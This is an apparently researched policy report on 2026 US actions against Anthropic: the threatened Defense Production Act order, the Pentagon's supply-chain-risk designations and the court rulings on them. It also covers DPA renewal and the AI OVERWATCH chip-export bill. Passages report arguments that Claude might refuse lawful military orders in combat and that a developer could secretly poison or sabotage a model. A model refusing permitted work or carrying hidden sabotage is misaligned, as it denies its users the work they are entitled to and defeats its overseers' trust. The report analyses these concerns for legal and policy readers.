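Without the contract terms, Claude might still have refused some requests because Anthropic trains it to do so, and changing this behavior would take further training. A senior defense official told Axios that the idea was to make the company adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards.

The government would again argue first from the act's text. Title I covers anyone the president finds capable of doing the work, and Anthropic knows best how to retrain Claude. The act's definition of "services" includes the development of a critical technology item, which could describe a new version of a frontier model. Agencies such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) have also maintained that they can make companies accept orders for things the companies do not ordinarily produce.

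Baker doubts that view. If Congress wanted to give presidents this power, Baker wrote, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law." Commerce's regulations support that doubt, since they ordinarily let a supplier refuse to provide an item it does not sell. The major questions doctrine would also be more useful to Anthropic against this view. If Title I lets a president redesign any product the military might use, it gives the president control over product design in much of the economy, and Congress never said it was granting that power.

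The nearest precedent comes from the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law that lets courts issue orders in support of their other powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused one request because the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer." The DPA gives the president an express power to compel companies, so the government would have a better argument than it had against Apple. The case still shows that a judge may see a difference between making a company hand over what it has and making it build something it opposes.

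Retraining would also give Anthropic its best First Amendment argument. The company could say that it expresses its values by deciding what Claude will and will not do, and that the order would make the company express different ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression, though several justices doubted how far this extends to algorithms. The government could reply that a model used only by soldiers on a classified network does not communicate anything to the public for Anthropic. Courts have not settled whether training a model is speech at all.

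A court might not need to settle the constitutional question. Judges often read an unclear statute narrowly to avoid such questions, and the government's weak statutory argument would make this easy. Anthropic would probably win. Even if it lost, a retraining order would be hard to enforce, because researchers could resign and a judge could not easily tell whether those who stayed were doing their best.

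### What a threat can do without an order

Rozenshtein argues that Hegseth's threat only had to be credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and that the legal uncertainty may have been useful to him. Other leading labs had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had done so for classified work. Anthropic refused, but a smaller company that depended more on the government might have given in, and then there would have been no order for a court to review.

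The threat also drew criticism in the Senate. Senator Warren said that Congress did not pass the DPA to let Trump and Hegseth "extort American companies," according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). She and Senator Andy Kim warned that using the act this way would destroy bipartisan support for it and weaken the United States in its competition with China. Republicans had earlier called Biden's much milder reporting requirement overreach.

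The two threats were also hard to reconcile, as Amodei argued in his refusal. A DPA order would have treated Claude as essential to national defense, while a designation would treat Anthropic as a danger to it. The Pentagon can partly answer this, since it might urgently need a product and still distrust the company that controls it. But it would have been hard to defend both measures in court at once.

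Hegseth may have preferred the designation because it did not require Anthropic to do anything. Under a DPA order, the Pentagon would have continued to depend on a supplier that was suing it.

### Munitions, minerals and oil

The administration used the DPA repeatedly later in 2026, but none of these actions resembled its threat to Anthropic. On June 11, during the war with Iran, Trump signed a memorandum about limits on munitions production. He found that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The act requires this finding for voluntary agreements, which fall under a different part of the law. These agreements let competing companies plan production together with some protection from antitrust law, and no company has to join.

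The order of July 30 did use Title I. The White House's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 101 of the Defense Production Act* (2026) covers "recoverable" critical minerals, such as metal shavings, worn-out magnets and black mass, the powder left after recyclers shred batteries. Trump made both findings needed to control the civilian market and told the commerce secretary to act on them. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes this as authority "to institute export restrictions." The administration aims to keep scrap in the country so that American recyclers can extract minerals that the United States otherwise imports.

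The first Trump administration had already used the DPA to restrict exports. In April 2020, FEMA used the allocation power to keep masks, gloves and respirators in the United States.

The minerals order needed strikingly little explanation. It runs to about a page, and its findings closely follow the wording of the statute. It includes no figures on how much scrap leaves the country or how much the military needs. It also lets the commerce secretary add "any other mineral or material" to the list of critical ones.

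*Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production* (Jeyaretnam, 2026) reports that Trump invoked the act again in October to increase oil production. Two weeks before the midterm elections, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest recipient of DPA money was a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. A broad definition of national defense makes it hard to tell whether officials chose a project like this for political reasons or to meet a real need. Republican support alone doesn't prove a political motive.

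### Could the minerals order extend to chips?

The July order probably does not cover new AI chips such as Blackwell, though it might cover old servers. Its phrase "other goods that have fully completed the manufacturing process" would include a finished chip if read alone, but the phrase appears in a list of scrap and end-of-life products, and the whole order concerns materials that recyclers can recover.

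Trump could sign a separate order for chips, and much of the same reasoning would apply to it. The DPA's definition of materials includes components and finished products. The Commerce Department's findings in its semiconductor tariff investigation would support a claim that chips are scarce and critical.

The second finding would be harder to justify. The military uses a small share of the world's AI chips, so it could probably get what it needs through priority orders without causing much hardship for other buyers. A president could still make the finding by repeating the words of the statute, as Trump did for minerals. That might not be enough if a court asked for evidence, but courts have traditionally deferred to presidents on questions of defense supply.

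A president has little reason to use the DPA to stop chip exports, because ECRA already allows this without findings about scarcity and with less risk of a lawsuit. The DPA would matter more inside the United States, where ECRA gives the president little power. Commerce could use it to decide which American companies got Nvidia's chips first. In a war, it might reasonably favor a lab working on missile defense over one training a video generator. It could also favor a lab that had pleased the president over one that had refused a demand, and the lab that refused could lose its place at the frontier after a few months without new chips.

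Title I lets a president allocate "services" and "facilities," which could include cloud computing and data centers, but the paragraph that requires a finding of scarcity before controlling the civilian market mentions only "material." The government could argue that it therefore needs no such finding to redistribute computing services. A cloud company could argue that Congress allowed presidents to control the civilian market only for materials. The company's reading seems more sensible, since under the government's reading a president would need more justification to ration materials than to ration the entire AI industry's computing power.

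### Renewal before December 11

The DPA's main powers, including all the compulsory powers in Title I, expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress extends them. Four sections have no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service. They include the rules on voluntary agreements, so a lapse would not by itself end the authority behind the June munitions memorandum, but the July export restrictions would be more vulnerable to one.

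If Congress had not extended the DPA in December 2025, it would have lapsed 25 days before Hegseth met Amodei. Agencies cannot add priority status to an existing contract during a lapse, as Haynes Boone explains, so Hegseth would have had to threaten Anthropic with something else.

Congress has not yet agreed on a longer renewal. The September stopgap put the DPA's extension in a list with food aid and fees on toxic chemicals, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division A* shows. Members have proposed two main approaches:

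| Proposal | New expiry date | Changes to Title I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPA Modernization Act | September 30, 2031 | Use only in declared emergencies or disasters; a time limit on controlling civilian markets |
| Palmer amendment | September 30, 2031 | None |

The first proposal sets a one-year time limit, according to bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026). A president could add up to 180 days by reporting to Congress that national defense required it, and could not delegate that decision. In June, a member filed an amendment with the House Rules Committee (2026) to put the same limits into the annual defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed the simple extension instead.

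Supporters of a simple extension can argue that suppliers need to know the rules years ahead, and that a president should not have to declare an emergency before preparing for one. The DPA Modernization Act would not satisfy critics such as Grabow, who object to subsidies for favored industries. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would raise the limit on unspent money that the DPA's fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion. It would also stop requiring an act of Congress for purchases and subsidies above a set amount. The bill would make it harder for presidents to compel companies but easier for the executive branch to subsidize them, although both powers carry a risk of favoritism.

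The bill's limits on Title I would not clearly have prevented the threat to Anthropic either, since Trump could have declared an emergency first. Congress could address the February dispute more directly by stating, as Baker suggests, whether a company must accept orders for products it does not ordinarily supply. It could also require a cabinet-level official to approve any order that overrides a supplier's safety restrictions, as it already does for chemical and biological weapons work.

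The expiry date gives members who want such changes much more bargaining power than a repeal bill would. Congress would probably have to override a veto to repeal the act, but either house can block a renewal. Members can therefore offer to renew the act in exchange for limits on it. If the president vetoes that bill, the powers expire, so a president who wants to keep them has a reason to accept the limits.

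Presidents have often gained from renewals. Congress has used some of them to broaden the definition of national defense, as the Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* recounts. Members also hesitate to interrupt routine military orders or spending under the act. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, more than twice what Congress had provided since 2020.

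Congress could reduce this pressure by giving different powers different expiry dates. It could renew ordinary priority orders for five years, and allocation and compelled contracting for one year at a time. Members who objected to a threat like Hegseth's could then let the disputed powers lapse while keeping the priority orders that protect military supplies.

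## Anthropic's supply-chain-risk designation in the courts

The designation that Hegseth chose instead of a DPA order rests on procurement law, which governs what the government buys and from whom. It led to the most direct court test so far of executive action against a frontier lab. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that one version of the designation, along with a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld a second version 2–1.

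### Two posts and two designations

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems. He added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic."

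That last order went far beyond military purchasing. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* that Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors and also supply the cloud computing Anthropic needs to operate. If the two companies had taken Hegseth literally, they would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic.

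The paperwork came afterwards. On March 2, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3. They were the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

Hegseth used two statutes. One is Section 3252 of Title 10, which Congress wrote to protect military computer systems. The other is Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

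| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Notice to the company | None under the statute | 30 days to respond, unless the need is urgent |
| Where the company can sue | Ordinary federal courts, with limits if the Pentagon restricts disclosure | The D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
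| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

Judges had almost no precedent to guide them. Endrias and Rozenshtein found no case law on either statute and only one publicly reported use, a 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company with reported Russian ties. That order covered only intelligence contracts.

Neither designation could justify everything in the two posts, and Trump's post cited no statute. Section 3252 lets the Pentagon keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems, including as a subcontractor, but doesn't let it cut off the supplier's private business. Excluding a company from the whole government under the 2018 act would require separate orders from the secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of national intelligence.

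### The effect on contractors and customers

Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Claude on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and the personnel office blocked access to it. State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and told them to write the ban into contracts.

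The measures also hurt Anthropic's business with companies that do no military work. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model on a contract for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, would cut its defense-related revenue by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

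In court, government lawyers described a much narrower ban. They said the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a Pentagon contract, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Under that reading, contractors could still use Claude for other customers, and even to write software for a military system under a general license. But by late August Hegseth had not withdrawn his post, and many contractors had reason to be more cautious than the law required. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

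### The California ruling

Anthropic filed both lawsuits on March 9. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the Section 3252 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. On August 27, she gave Anthropic final judgment on most of its claims without a trial.

To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

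Lin relied heavily on officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling," and Trump had called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY." Both posts appeared the day after Amodei publicly rejected the Pentagon's terms, and before anyone had written the required risk assessment. Michael's memo was even more damaging because it was the government's formal justification. In it, he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason a manageable contract dispute had become a security threat.

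The government replied that it had acted because of Anthropic's contract terms and would have seen the same risk if the company had said nothing in public. The timeline gives this argument some support. Hegseth issued his ultimatum at a meeting on February 24, two days before Amodei's statement. By Anthropic's own account, he threatened there to cut the company off from every agency and from anyone affiliated with the Pentagon unless it accepted his terms. He could therefore say that he carried out the threat because Anthropic had refused those terms.

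Lin answered that the dispute was already public by February 24, and that the record showed no concern about supply-chain risk before then. The Pentagon had worked under Anthropic's restrictions for about two years, and in that time had given the company an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after an 18-month investigation, a top-secret facility clearance. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a new contract. Lin thought an official who feared sabotage would not have written that.

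She also declined to apply *Pickering* balancing, a test that gives the government more freedom to respond to speech by its employees and contractors. In her view, a boycott that reached private business used the government's power over the public and was not a decision about its own contracts. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

The technical evidence further weakened the government's case. Michael had warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and cannot see the military's prompts. To update Claude, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. The government did not dispute this but argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future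 model. It conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model; the only difference was that officials did not trust Anthropic.

Lin concluded that Section 3252 covers hidden sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier's open refusal of contract terms. She also found serious procedural errors. Hegseth had told Congress that less intrusive measures were unavailable but had not discussed any. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the Pentagon had used one from Michael, its own negotiator. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's order to contractors and did not defend it.

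Anthropic also won its due process claim, because the government had given it no chance to respond before labeling it a security risk. Lin relied on several D.C. Circuit decisions. In the most recent, from August 18, the court held that the Pentagon must give Hesai, a Chinese technology company, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

Anthropic argued that Trump's government-wide ban was ultra vires because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized it. Lin rejected this claim, which matters for presidential power more broadly. She held that Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked constitutional authority to tell agencies what to stop using. She still blocked agencies from carrying out the ban because it was retaliatory and violated due process. The same order would have been much harder to challenge if Trump had issued it quietly and with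 a neutral explanation.

Her ruling does not require the Pentagon to use Claude. It can still choose another supplier or end its contracts lawfully.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had a worse start in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the Section 4713 designation while it considered the case. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the court accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm. But with the United States at war with Iran, the judges gave more weight to military control over AI purchases than to a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company."

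At the May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports. In September, they formed the majority that upheld the designation. Katsas, who also wrote *Changji Esquel*, held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the majority's view, weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. The majority found "ample support" for the designation, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

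The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. There is a reasonable case for this view. A developer shapes what a model will refuse to do, and testers can try only a small fraction of the requests that soldiers might make. Anthropic had openly said that it objected to some lawful military uses. Even a commander who did not consider the company an enemy could worry that its next model would refuse an order in combat. Judges are poorly placed to estimate how likely such a refusal is, and people could die if they get it wrong.

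Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, made a similar argument against Lin's decision. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he agreed with her that national security should not end judicial review. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology."

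But this reasoning could apply to almost any software company, since every AI developer can influence its next model and many suppliers restrict how customers use their products. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, criticizes the ruling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for leaving contractors unsure what counts as a risk.

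Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she did not think Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk. President George H. W. Bush appointed her, so the panel did not divide by party. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its decision even though Congress's own words showed what threats it had in mind. Endrias and Rozenshtein had noted that the debates over the 2018 act concerned foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei.

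On October 13 Anthropic asked the same panel or the full court ("en banc") to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. The panel had allowed him to act immediately on urgent national security grounds.

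The court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. If it agrees to rehear this one, it will normally set aside the panel's judgment in the meantime.

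### How both rulings can stand

Each court ruled on a separate designation, so the government can obey both decisions. It can keep Anthropic out of Pentagon purchases under Section 4713, but cannot use the Section 3252 designation or enforce Trump's wider ban. This favors the Pentagon because Anthropic has to defeat both designations.

The wording of the statutes explains part of the difference. Section 3252 requires a risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. Section 4713 covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. A company that trains a model to refuse certain military tasks could arguably manipulate the model's function without being an adversary. Anthropic can reply that "manipulate" appears in a list with sabotage and malicious changes, so Congress probably meant something equally hostile.

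Lin also had more evidence of punishment. She was reviewing the ban covering every agency and the boycott of Anthropic's private business, which had little to do with protecting military systems. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower decision about what the Pentagon buys. Lin could consider sworn statements and Michael's email in addition to the government's official file, whereas an appeals court that reviews an agency's decision directly usually relies on that file.

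The two courts also deferred to the government to different degrees. Lin accepted that officials deserve deference on national security, but required a concrete reason to suspect Anthropic of sabotage. The D.C. Circuit's majority was willing to let Hegseth decide how much uncertainty the military should tolerate.

Despite these differences, the two rulings conflict on the Constitution. Hegseth made both designations on the same day and in the same dispute, yet Lin found that he had violated Anthropic's First Amendment and due process rights, while the D.C. Circuit found no constitutional violation. Neither court has to follow the other. The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, had paused the government's appeal of Lin's March order to wait for the D.C. Circuit. Axios expected another appeal after her August ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). If the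 Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin, the Supreme Court may have to resolve the conflict.

### How well the courts protected Anthropic

Lin acted fast enough to prevent much of the damage. She blocked the broadest measures 27 days after the two posts, whereas importers waited more than a year for the Supreme Court to strike down the emergency tariffs. But the D.C. Circuit left the Section 4713 designation in force for the 200 days it took to decide the case. The Pentagon's original 180-day deadline for removing Claude would have passed more than three weeks before the court ruled. Importers had a right to refunds, but Anthropic probably cannot recover the sales it lost in the meantime, even if it eventually wins in the D.C. Circuit, because the APA does not allow claims for money damages.

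The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation rose during the litigation. Lin attributed this to her March order, but Anthropic also had bargaining power that few suppliers have when they sue the government, because security agencies wanted its new Mythos model. By mid-April the company was discussing Mythos with senior White House officials. News reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

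Officials' public statements helped Anthropic a great deal in California but evidently did not change the result in Washington. Even Lin's approach gives future officials a reason to hide their motives. A secretary who wanted to punish a lab could say nothing in public, wait a few weeks and sign a longer memo about model security. Judges could still look for contradictions, such as a friendly email about a new contract, but a smaller or more careful group of officials might not leave any. Requirements to assess alternatives and give advance notice therefore matter because a court can enforce them without deciding what an official was thinking.

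A smaller company might not have been able to sue. In the D.C. Circuit alone, Anthropic filed seven main briefs and motions totaling about 33,000 words, along with four volumes of documents, while fighting a second case in California. If the two cases took 5,000 hours of lawyers' time at $1,000 an hour, the bill would be $5 million. That is small beside the billions Anthropic said it could lose, but a startup with a $2 million Pentagon contract would have spent more than the contract was worth. If the startup could afford only the California case, the designation challenged in the D.C. Circuit would have stayed in force even if it won completely in California.

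Federal law lets businesses with a net worth of up to $7 million and no more than 500 employees recover some legal costs, but only if they win and the government's position was not substantially justified. Civil liberties groups sometimes represent clients for free. The American Civil Liberties Union, the Cato Institute and 149 former judges joined briefs supporting Anthropic, though a less famous company might not have attracted them. A startup also could not count on its larger customers to sue for it, because a contractor with billions of dollars in Pentagon business can usually replace one small supplier more cheaply than it can challenge the defense secretary.

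## Congress's attempt to review chip sales to China

Anthropic could sue because the government had injured it. Almost nobody is similarly injured when BIS approves a chip sale to China, so opponents of these sales have turned to Congress. Their main bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's best chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to review licenses for less powerful ones. During the ban, the president could not choose to allow sales of the best chips. The review would give Congress more information but little power to stop a sale, because the president could veto its objection. By December 3, 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to put the bill into the NDAA, the annual defense policy law.

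### From GAIN AI to OVERWATCH

Congress first tried to give American buyers priority for advanced AI chips. In September 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, proposed that chipmakers offer these chips to American companies before selling them to China and other "countries of concern," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* (2025). The idea came from the GAIN AI Act, a bill by Republican Senator Jim Banks. The Senate passed it as part of the defense bill that October, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

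Nvidia and the White House then lobbied against the measure, and it did not appear in the final law. Senator Jim Banks maintains in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the measure's core principles survived in BIS's January 2026 rule on the H200, which requires exporters to certify that American orders come first. But BIS can quickly change that rule without Congress, which it could not have done with a statute.

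Representative Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the OVERWATCH Act on December 18, 2025, ten days after Trump announced the H200 sales. His committee approved it 42–2 in January 2026 (Khawam, *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote "Correct" when he shared a post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority.

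About a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days. Their posts used similar wording, and two contained the same typo. Several claimed that the bill would let the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "greenlight" chip sales to China. The publication Model Republic linked some of the accounts to a public relations firm but did not identify who had paid for the posts. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the bill, but the company has not confirmed any connection to the campaign.

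Three Republican and three Democratic senators, including Banks and Warren, introduced a Senate version in April. In July the bill went into the manager's amendment, a large package of agreed changes to the Senate's defense bill. But Democrats voted against starting debate on the defense bill because they objected to its cost and to the Iran war, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report that Senator Jim Banks reposted. The defense bill then stalled until after the November elections.

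### Which chips the bill covers

Leaders had not released the final text by December 4. The two latest full versions are the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) and the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Mast offered to the House defense bill in June. Both use identical definitions to sort the chips into two groups. BIS would have to notify Congress before licensing a "covered" chip for China, and would have to refuse every application for a "restricted" one.

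| Chip | Total processing performance | Treatment of sales to China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia H20 | About 2,370 | Review, because of its fast memory |
| Nvidia H200 | About 15,800 | Review |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | Review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | About 36,000 | Ban |
| Hypothetical chip first sold in 2027 | 10,000 | Ban |

The main limit is 21,000 units, the same as in the H200 rule. The provision in the last row would stop Nvidia from replacing a banned Blackwell chip with a new model slightly under that limit, because any data center chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, would be restricted at 4,800 units. But both texts exclude products that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers. Nvidia might argue that this exception covers the RTX Pro graphics cards that Chinese companies have ordered in large numbers.

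In these texts the ban has no end date, but BIS could start changing the technical definitions two years after the administration sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race with China. Any change would need a majority vote of an interagency committee, 30 days' consultation with Congress and a finding that it would not harm national security. The July version reportedly shortened the ban from two years to 18 months. That concession matters to Trump because, if the period began in late December 2026, 18 months would end about seven months before he leaves office, and two years would end less than a month before.

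Neither text lets the president waive the ban in an emergency. Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, finds this defensible, arguing that no plausible emergency would require the United States to send advanced AI chips to China, Russia or Iran. Both texts would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips and make BIS refuse new ones until two weeks after the administration submitted its strategy. Even H200 sales would therefore stop at first.

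The ban's unusually strong wording, that BIS "shall deny all licenses," is the kind of clear prohibition the court in *Changji Esquel* wanted before it would rule against an agency. A president who licensed a Blackwell sale anyway would also be defying Congress over foreign commerce, which would put the decision in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. But it would still be hard to find a plaintiff with standing.

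The bill would not affect the approvals for the United Arab Emirates. Its review and ban would apply to buyers based or headquartered in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, or owned by a parent company there. The secretary of state could add other countries under an American arms embargo, but the UAE is not under one. The bill would loosen controls for most of the world, because it would let approved American cloud companies send covered chips abroad without a license if they kept ownership and control of them.

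### Congress could only object

Under Mast's June text, BIS must send a proposed license to two committees and wait 30 days before issuing it. BIS may not issue the license if Congress "enacts a joint resolution" against it in that time. If Congress does nothing, the sale can go ahead. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* is therefore wrong to describe an early version of the bill as giving Congress "ultimate control" over these sales. Jeffries could not approve a sale, and to block one over a veto he would need two-thirds of each house, including many Republicans.

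The difference decides who benefits from delay and disagreement:

| What happens in Congress | If Congress had to approve sales | Under the June OVERWATCH text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither house votes | No sale | Sale allowed |
| One house objects | No sale | Sale allowed |
| Both houses object by narrow majorities and the president vetoes the resolution | No sale | Sale allowed |
| Two-thirds of both houses override the veto within 30 days | No sale | No sale |

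Congress would have less time than the last row suggests. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure, which usually means 11 or 12 calendar days. If the president used them all, Congress would have two days for an override only if both houses passed the resolution within about 16 days of receiving the license. For licenses that arrive between July 10 and September 7, the June text lengthens BIS's wait to 60 days but does not change the 30 days in the clause on the resolution. Congress could pass an ordinary law later, but the chips might already be in China.

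Mast's June text also drops the procedure for forcing a vote. The U.S. House of Representatives' original *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) borrowed a fast track from arms sales law that lets senators bring a resolution to the floor without waiting for the committee chairman and limits debate so that opponents cannot filibuster it. The Senate's April bill does not provide for a resolution at all and requires only the notice and the waiting period.

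That omission changes little. Congress can always pass a law to stop a sale, whether or not an earlier statute provides for it. Without a fast track, the June text mainly authorizes Congress to do something it could already do. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the version agreed in December would give Congress a 30-day window to block licenses. Its value will depend a good deal on whether negotiators restored the fast track.

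The paperwork might restrain officials more than the vote. In both texts, BIS must certify four things before it licenses a covered chip:

- The buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or hacking capabilities and will not do so, and the government has no information to the contrary.
- The sale will not harm the American defense industry or make chips scarcer for American buyers.
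- The sale will not reduce the American lead in total computing power.
- The sale will not harm national security.

The first statement would be hard to make about Tencent, which has received H200s under an American license although the Defense Department lists it as a Chinese military company. The third might be hard to make about any large sale. BIS would have to attach its analysis, and the director of national intelligence could add a dissenting assessment. An official who signed anyway would face little risk in court, because the bill puts these duties inside ECRA, and Congress exempted decisions under that law from ordinary judicial review. But a committee could later compare the official's signed statement with the evidence.

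### The record of arms sales

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the review as the process Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the executive branch notifies Congress of a major sale 30 days in advance, or 15 days for NATO members and some other allies. Congress can then pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Since the *Chadha* ruling ended legislative vetoes, such a resolution has required the president's signature or a veto override.

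Khawam reports that members have introduced about 300 such resolutions and that none has blocked a sale. In 2019, the Trump administration declared an emergency to skip the review for sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Congress passed three resolutions to block those sales. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes.

The figure of 300 makes the system look weaker than it is, because most of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department usually gives committee leaders 20 to 40 days to review planned sales privately. If a committee's chairman or senior minority member places a "hold," the department generally does not send the formal notice until the objection is settled. Some sales are therefore changed or dropped without a vote. Presidents tolerate this practice because it avoids public fights that could embarrass a foreign government, and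 because Congress might otherwise tighten the law.

But a hold has no legal force. In February 2025 the Trump administration ignored one and notified Congress of $8 billion in arms sales to Israel. The OVERWATCH Act would require formal notice, but it could not create the custom of consulting Congress beforehand, and Khawam doubts that this custom would develop under an administration that opposes the law. Without that custom, Congress would have a month to evaluate a complicated sale it had only just heard about.

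Khawam would still rather review frontier chip sales than ban them, because a review can adapt to a new technology or a new relationship with China, while a ban can outlast its reasons if Congress never repeals it. That is a fair concern about permanent bans, but the arms sales record suggests that a president determined to sell Blackwell chips would win almost every review. If Congress thinks such sales are dangerous, a ban that BIS can reconsider after 18 months seems the better way to stop them.

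### Tracking chips and restricting equipment

The Senate's manager's amendment included two other bills. The Chip Security Act, sponsored by Republican Senator Tom Cotton, would require companies to track where their advanced chips go after export and to report diversion or tampering. It would narrow the president's choices least, because the executive branch would still decide who may buy chips. It might also make approvals easier. According to a version posted by the House Rules Committee (2025), better detection of smuggling would allow more flexible controls and larger shipments to partner countries.

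The tracking requirement has also softened. The 2025 text ordered the commerce secretary to require a security mechanism on covered chips within a year. Representative Bill Huizenga's June 2026 version, in another House Rules Committee *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), begins with an assessment of which mechanisms would work. According to Faisal, the December version would allow inventory monitoring in place of location tracking.

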